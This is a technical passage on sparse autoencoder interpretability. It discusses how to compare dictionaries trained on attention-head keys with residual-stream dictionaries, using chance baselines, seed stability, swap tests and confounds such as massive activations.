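Pushing forward depends on the basis because it compares angles between keys. The remedies for squared error also work here. For keys, one can replace the dot product $a\cdot b$ in the cosine with $a^\top\mathbb E[qq^\top]\,b$, as in Yao and colleagues' distance. For values, one can multiply both directions by $W_O$.

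Chance matches are also closer in fewer dimensions. Among 24,576 random directions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine of about 0.14 in 768 dimensions but nearly 0.5 in 64. The usual threshold of 0.7 is therefore easier to reach by chance for keys. A good check is to rotate one dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. When Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, no rotated pair reached 0.7 in their 512-dimensional residual stream. The same check on keys would show how many matches to expect by chance.

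Each key feature can be pulled back to a direction in the residual stream, $W_K^\top e_j$, because $e_j\cdot(W_K x) = (W_K^\top e_j)\cdot x$. This direction always lies in the 64-dimensional subspace that $W_K$ reads. A randomly oriented $w_i$ has only about $\sqrt{64/768}\approx 29\%$ of its length in that subspace, so its cosine with any pulled-back direction is at most about 0.29. Projecting $w_i$ onto the subspace first removes this limit but makes chance matches closer.

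Comparing features by their activations avoids the problem of coordinates. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two features can share a direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. In practice, comparisons by activation and by direction usually agree within one space. The activations of Lim and colleagues' stable features had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of the best match by direction, and at most 0.03 with those of the second-best. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also found that matching by direction and matching by activation ranked SAE methods for an image model in the same order.

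However, matching features one-to-one by activation can mistake a merged feature for a new one. If a key feature merges $n$ residual features that are equally common, equally strong and never active together, its similarity to each one (measured as correlation without subtracting the means) is $1/\sqrt n$, by a formula that Suvorikova and colleagues derive for split features. With 50 merged features, the similarity is only 0.14. It is therefore worth checking whether several residual features together predict the key feature.

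### Swapping one dictionary into the other's job

Swapping one dictionary's reconstructed keys for the other's tests whether the differences between the dictionaries affect the head's attention pattern. The pattern $\hat A^{\text{res}}$ uses the keys $W_K\hat x$, computed from the residual dictionary's reconstruction $\hat x$, while $\hat A^{\text{key}}$ uses the key dictionary's reconstruction. Both use the model's own queries. If the two patterns are equally accurate at the same L0, the key dictionary offers no advantage in explaining where the head attends, even if few of its features match those of the residual dictionary.

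This test should also be less sensitive to the seed than counting matches. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features did little harm to reconstruction or prediction, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

One can also swap single features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from an image model and recorded the change δ in the model's output. Li then removed the feature's match from another seed's SAE instead, recorded the change δ′, and computed

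$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert\delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

A matched pair passed if its error was at most 0.25. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. None passed when the second SAE had random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches. For an attention head, δ could be the change in the attention pattern.

Li also gives the error at the layer where the features are removed as $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the similarity of their activations, and r is the ratio of their activation sizes. Even if two features have identical activations, a cosine of 0.7 gives an error of 2 − 1.4 = 0.6, so many pairs that count as matches by the usual threshold would fail this test.

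### What would a 40% match rate mean?

Consider an example with invented figures. A key dictionary has 1,000 features, and 400 of them match a feature in the residual dictionary. The table shows two possible match rates between residual dictionaries with different seeds:

| | Residual dictionaries match at 45% | Residual dictionaries match at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Matches expected if only the seed differed | 450 | 900 |
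| Matches found | 400 | 400 |
| Missing matches | 50 | 500 |

If only 45% of the residual dictionary's features found a match after retraining with a new seed, retraining would lose nearly as many matches as switching to keys did, and the 40% match with the key dictionary would be weak evidence about the head. If 90% found a match, the change of seed would account for only about 100 of the 600 features unmatched in the key dictionary.

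For a rough estimate, let s be the share of key features that are really residual-stream features, and b the chance that a residual dictionary contains any given one of them. If no features match by chance, the match rate is s × b. A match rate of 0.40 then gives an s of 0.40/0.45, or about 89%, if b is 0.45, and 0.40/0.90, or about 44%, if b is 0.90.

Even the second case isn't conclusive without another baseline, because the key dictionary could be the unstable one. If two key dictionaries match on only 40% of their features, most of the unmatched key features may be artefacts of training on keys. A better design would train several dictionaries of each kind and look for key features that recur in nearly every key run but have no match in any residual run. These would be the best candidates for features specific to the head.

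### Holding everything else fixed

The baseline only helps if the dictionaries being compared were trained under similar conditions. Six differences could each produce a mismatch:

- *Width.* Larger dictionaries split and combine features, and Paulo and Belrose found that they also match less well across seeds.
- *Dead features.* The number of live features matters more than the nominal width. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights, and the share of live features that matched across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in one SAE only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived, and they suspect that a smaller dictionary would have given much of the same benefit.
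- *L0.* In Lim and colleagues' SAEs for a small Pythia model, 64% of features were stable across three seeds with 64 active per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. Dead features explain only part of the last figure, since just 16% of the live ones were stable. Equal L0 is also not an equal constraint on a 64-dimensional key and a 768-dimensional residual vector, so a fair comparison needs several values.
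- *Loss.* The choice between TopK and an $L_1$ penalty can change stability a great deal. If one dictionary minimises squared error and the other reproduces attention patterns, the comparison also mixes the effect of the loss with that of the space.
- *Normalisation.* Heads read normalised vectors, but many residual-stream SAEs reconstruct the vectors before normalisation.
- *Position.* In Farrell's previous-token head, most features represented positions in the text, so training on longer texts could add features without any change in the head. In rotary models, keys recorded after the rotation contain position information that the residual stream lacks.

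Normalisation matters because a few coordinates can take extremely large values, called massive activations, often at the first token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these activations can put 70% to 99.9% of the residual stream's variance along one direction. Each TopK SAE reconstructs this direction from a different set of features. In the worst-affected models, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal most harmed prediction had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

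When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Normalising each vector by its own standard deviation should also shrink these outliers, so a key dictionary could differ from one trained on the raw residual stream for this reason alone. Training both dictionaries on normalised inputs, or both on keys computed from those inputs, would avoid this.

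Leaving out the first token is a less reliable fix. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Many heads use the first token as an attention sink, so leaving it out also removes one of the keys that most affect their attention patterns.
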